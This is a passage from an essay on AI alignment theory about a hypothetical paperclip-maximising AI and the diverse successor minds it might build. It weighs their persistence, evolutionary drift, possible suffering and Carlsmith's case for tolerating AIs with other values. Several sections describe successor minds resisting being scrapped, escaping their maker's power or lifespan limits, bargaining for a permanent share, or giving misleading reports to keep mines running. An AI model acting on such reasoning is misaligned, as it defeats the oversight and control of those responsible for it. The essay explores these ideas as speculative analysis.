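In these models, the group settles on a solution only if the differences end in agreement. Smaldino and colleagues note that most of the studies assume everyone has the same goal, and they warn that diverse interests can erode cooperation. The paperclip mind would get useful disagreement from distance alone. Its mines would use different methods for years before news of them travelled between sites, and could then adopt the best one because they all had the same goal.

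The reasons a maker might have for building minds unlike itself therefore lead to quite different populations:

| Reason | What would differ among the successors |
|---|---|
| Distance and local conditions | Beliefs, skills and tasks |
| Better group search | Methods of search |
| Savings in storage | Parts of the goal that almost never matter |
| Disagreement that spurs inquiry | Mostly beliefs, with some small tastes |
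| Rivals that can see goals | Final goals, though makers with the same rivals would choose similar ones |
| Supervision costs | Final goals, though one broad interest might suit every helper |
| Helpers' limited abilities | Final goals, with a different one for each kind of weakness |

A maker would create successors with the most diverse values if several of the last three reasons applied at once. The paperclip mind might then have buyers that cared about honesty, negotiators that cared about blue pebbles, and forgetful miners that loved new places.

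From outside, such a population could still look like a single mind. nostalgebraist uses the term "wrapper-mind" for a mind built around a fixed goal. A commenter under nostalgebraist's *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (2022) suggests that an efficient civilisation might act as if it had one goal while consisting of many human-like minds that bargain with one another. The commenter compares this to physics, where we can work out an object's motion step by step from Newton's laws or find the whole path at once by minimising a quantity called the action. Salamon made a similar point about what it means to outcompete someone. But the commenter's minds arrive at their joint goal by bargaining, so a maker would have to ensure that the bargaining always favoured paperclips.

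### How long the differences would last

A paperclip weighs about a gram, so a miner made from a tonne of suitable metal could be turned into about a million paperclips. The paperclip mind should keep the miner running as long as it expects the miner to add more than a million paperclips, and then scrap it for the metal. The same reasoning applies to every helper, and eventually to the mind itself.

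In *The Last Paperclip*, the probes begin to turn one another into paperclips when they have used up everything else. By an informal rule, the probe that has made more paperclips survives. The last two probes, which are old friends, compare their totals, and the one with the lower total lets the other take it apart.

A maker that cares only about how many paperclips ever exist should usually delay making them while it can still gather more material. A civilisation of miners and explorers might therefore last for billions of years before the maker began to scrap it.

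The probe in the story cooperates because it wants paperclips. A mathematician that wanted theorems would have no reason to accept being scrapped, and if it could foresee being scrapped, it would have a strong reason to prevent it. The maker could limit its successors' power or lifespans, but the successors most likely to outlast their usefulness are the ones that escape those limits.

Another commenter under *wrapper-minds are the enemy* argues that if a paperclip maximiser has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war against a staple maximiser, the two will divide the universe in that proportion instead of fighting. Helpers that had become strong enough could get a permanent share in the same way, without fighting their maker. Value diversity would then last because trying to end it would leave the maker worse off, even if the diversity was no longer useful.

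Even without a rebellion, the successors' goals could change through natural selection. In the short essay *Let's make paperclips!*, Venkat Arun argues that this depends on whether a central authority keeps enforcing the original goal. Without one, a machine that shifted a little energy from making paperclips to copying itself would leave more descendants. Eventually the machines might make paperclips only out of inherited habit, or not at all.

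How fast this would happen depends on the number of generations. Suppose a fleet of a million machines includes one defector. In each generation, a loyal machine leaves 1.8 machines and a defector leaves 2, because the loyal machine spends a tenth of its resources on paperclips. After 20 generations, the fleet has more than one machine for each of 100 billion stars, but only about 8 in a million are defectors. The defectors don't match the loyal machines in number until about generation 131.

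A commenter under *The Last Paperclip* objects to the idea that evolution would simply start again. Evolution needs copying, inherited variation, and enough rounds of selection. Exponential growth could fill the universe in a few generations, and the maker could use cryptographic signatures to reject nearly all faulty copies. People who try to create open-ended evolution in computers often find that it soon stalls.

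Machines with different goals could still emerge after the fleet had filled the galaxy. If machines wore out every thousand years and competed to supply the replacements, the remaining 111 generations would take 111,000 years, not much longer than a signal needs to cross the galaxy. Signatures would slow this drift by catching copying errors. They would help less with machines whose goals had changed through learning, since a maker that wants flexible helpers has to let them learn.

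A central authority might not remove every defector either. Arun compares defectors to cancer cells and expects some to survive wherever finding them takes more resources than tolerating them. If inspecting a machine uses up the equivalent of 0.01 paperclips and catching a defector saves 10, inspections are worthwhile only while more than one machine in 1,000 is a defector. A population of a billion machines could then contain up to a million defectors. (If defectors multiply, the maker should count the harm their descendants would do, and inspect more often.)

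But selection needn't increase value diversity. All the successful defectors in this example share the goal of copying themselves. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* also predicts convergence, but on a different goal. It argues that competition favours agents whose goals lead them to become more intelligent, learn more about the world and keep their options open, so the pursuit of intelligence itself would win in the end, rather than human morality or paperclips. As with makers that face the same rivals, competition could replace one narrow goal with another.

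### Would these minds be worth having?

Arun is more hopeful about what a paperclip civilisation would be like to live in, at least for machines. It would need mining, space travel, fusion research and intelligence to coordinate them. Creative thought might require play and art. If the maker ran agents with different software to see which did best, some might form partnerships and communities, with something like friendship or hatred. Evolution favoured only replication, yet it produced people, who now have music and science. Arun doesn't claim that this civilisation would be good for humans, who might no longer exist.

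Chlipala also argues from evolution that if important parts of human experience helped people survive, designers of other intelligent minds should include similar mechanisms, because these would be useful for many goals.

This comparison has the same weakness as the evolutionary argument for varied wants, because a capable maker has options that evolution lacked. The maker would leave out play if its helpers could explore just as well without it. The hopeful picture therefore depends on limits the maker can't remove, such as a helper's poor memory.

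Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes how a rich economy could lose everything of value. In one scenario, uploaded human minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, until the economy contains much intelligence but nobody conscious. In another, conscious minds remain but give up humour, love, games and art, because those who spend time on them lose out to those who only work. Bostrom's remedy is a singleton that controls the competition. That wouldn't help if the singleton were the paperclip mind, which would care about art only if it led to more paperclips.

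An economy without anyone conscious in it would at least contain no suffering. One of Chlipala's readers pointed out that a council of diverse minds on every planet could still have no value to us, and that the minds might be in constant torment if that produced paperclips faster. Another came to find the argument partly comforting but would still prefer an empty universe to one full of minds worrying about their paperclips. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, has long worried that an AI indifferent to suffering could cause a great deal of it through the workers it builds and the minds it simulates.

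A mind that works all the time wouldn't necessarily suffer just because a person in its place would. *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, considers this possibility for emulations, which are software copies of human minds. Most people would hate never seeing their loved ones again, but such a worker might not. A mathematician that wanted nothing but mathematics might enjoy every hour of a life that would make a human miserable.

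The maker's goal gives it little reason to care whether its helpers' lives are pleasant or terrible. A helper that receives a reward of 1 for each useful hour and 0 for each wasted one will make the same choices as a helper that receives 0 and −1, as long as neither can stop working. The maker therefore gets the same number of paperclips from both. Perhaps the first would have a pleasant life and the second a terrible one, but nobody knows whether the sign of a reward has anything to do with how a mind feels. Chlipala also asks whether negative rewards always count as torment.

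The maker would prefer one kind of reward over the other if its helpers could quit. Suppose that each helper unavoidably wastes a tenth of its hours, and receives 0 for every hour after it quits. Over 100 hours of work, a helper that receives 1 for each useful hour can expect 90, so it will stay. A helper that receives −1 for each wasted hour can expect −10, so it will quit at once. The maker might therefore choose the first kind of reward, but it might equally choose the second and prevent its helpers from quitting.

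Deliberate cruelty seems less likely than indifference. A commenter under *wrapper-minds are the enemy* argues that an AI would pursue suffering for its own sake only if it cared about something quite specific to humans, and so expects suffering mainly as a by-product. But an AI that makes helpers might find that pain trains them fastest, or that rivals would give something up to have them spared.

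### How to treat minds with other values

People could share the universe with a maker and its successors, and would then have to decide how to treat them. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith (2024) imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people whose one odd habit is spending their money on paperclips, stacked in their garages and back gardens. Most liberal societies would leave them alone, as they leave stamp collectors alone, even though the metal could have been put to better use.

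Carlsmith uses the sect to separate two fears about AIs with other values. One is that they will kill people and take their property. The other is that they will gain most of the world's power and fill the future with things people consider worthless. People may use unusual force to defend themselves against killers and thieves, but not normally against someone who simply wants different things. If the paperclip sect grew rich by honest trade, respected everyone's rights and came to own most of the galaxies, it would be much more like a country that had won a race to settle empty land than like an invader.

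Carlsmith doesn't think this makes the outcome acceptable, because using almost everything within reach to make paperclips would be a catastrophic waste even if every human had a large and secure home. But he thinks that people who woke up in a peaceful civilisation of paperclip makers, with no suffering, should mostly leave it alone.

Among a maker's possible successors, the mathematicians might be like the sect if they respected other people's property, but a love of mathematics doesn't make them do so. The successors most likely to be like the sect are those built to value honest dealing because their maker's trading partners insisted on it. A maker with no rivals has less reason to build such successors.

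Carlsmith is unusually open to extending tolerance to minds that aren't conscious, though some people would say it is owed only to those that are. This is partly because we understand consciousness so poorly, and partly because people developed many of the norms of tolerance to help them cooperate, and cooperation doesn't depend on what the other side feels. Carlsmith also suggests that if humans built an AI to carry out everyone's considered wishes, they should probably include the wishes of sophisticated AIs that already lived among them.

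This tolerance has limits. Parents may raise their children in their own way but may not torture them at home, and Carlsmith thinks the same rule should protect digital minds. A paperclip civilisation that kept to its own planets would therefore have no right to be left alone if its miners were suffering. Outsiders would need to find out whether they were, and might not be able to rely on the miners' own reports, since their maker would have designed them to say whatever kept the mines running.
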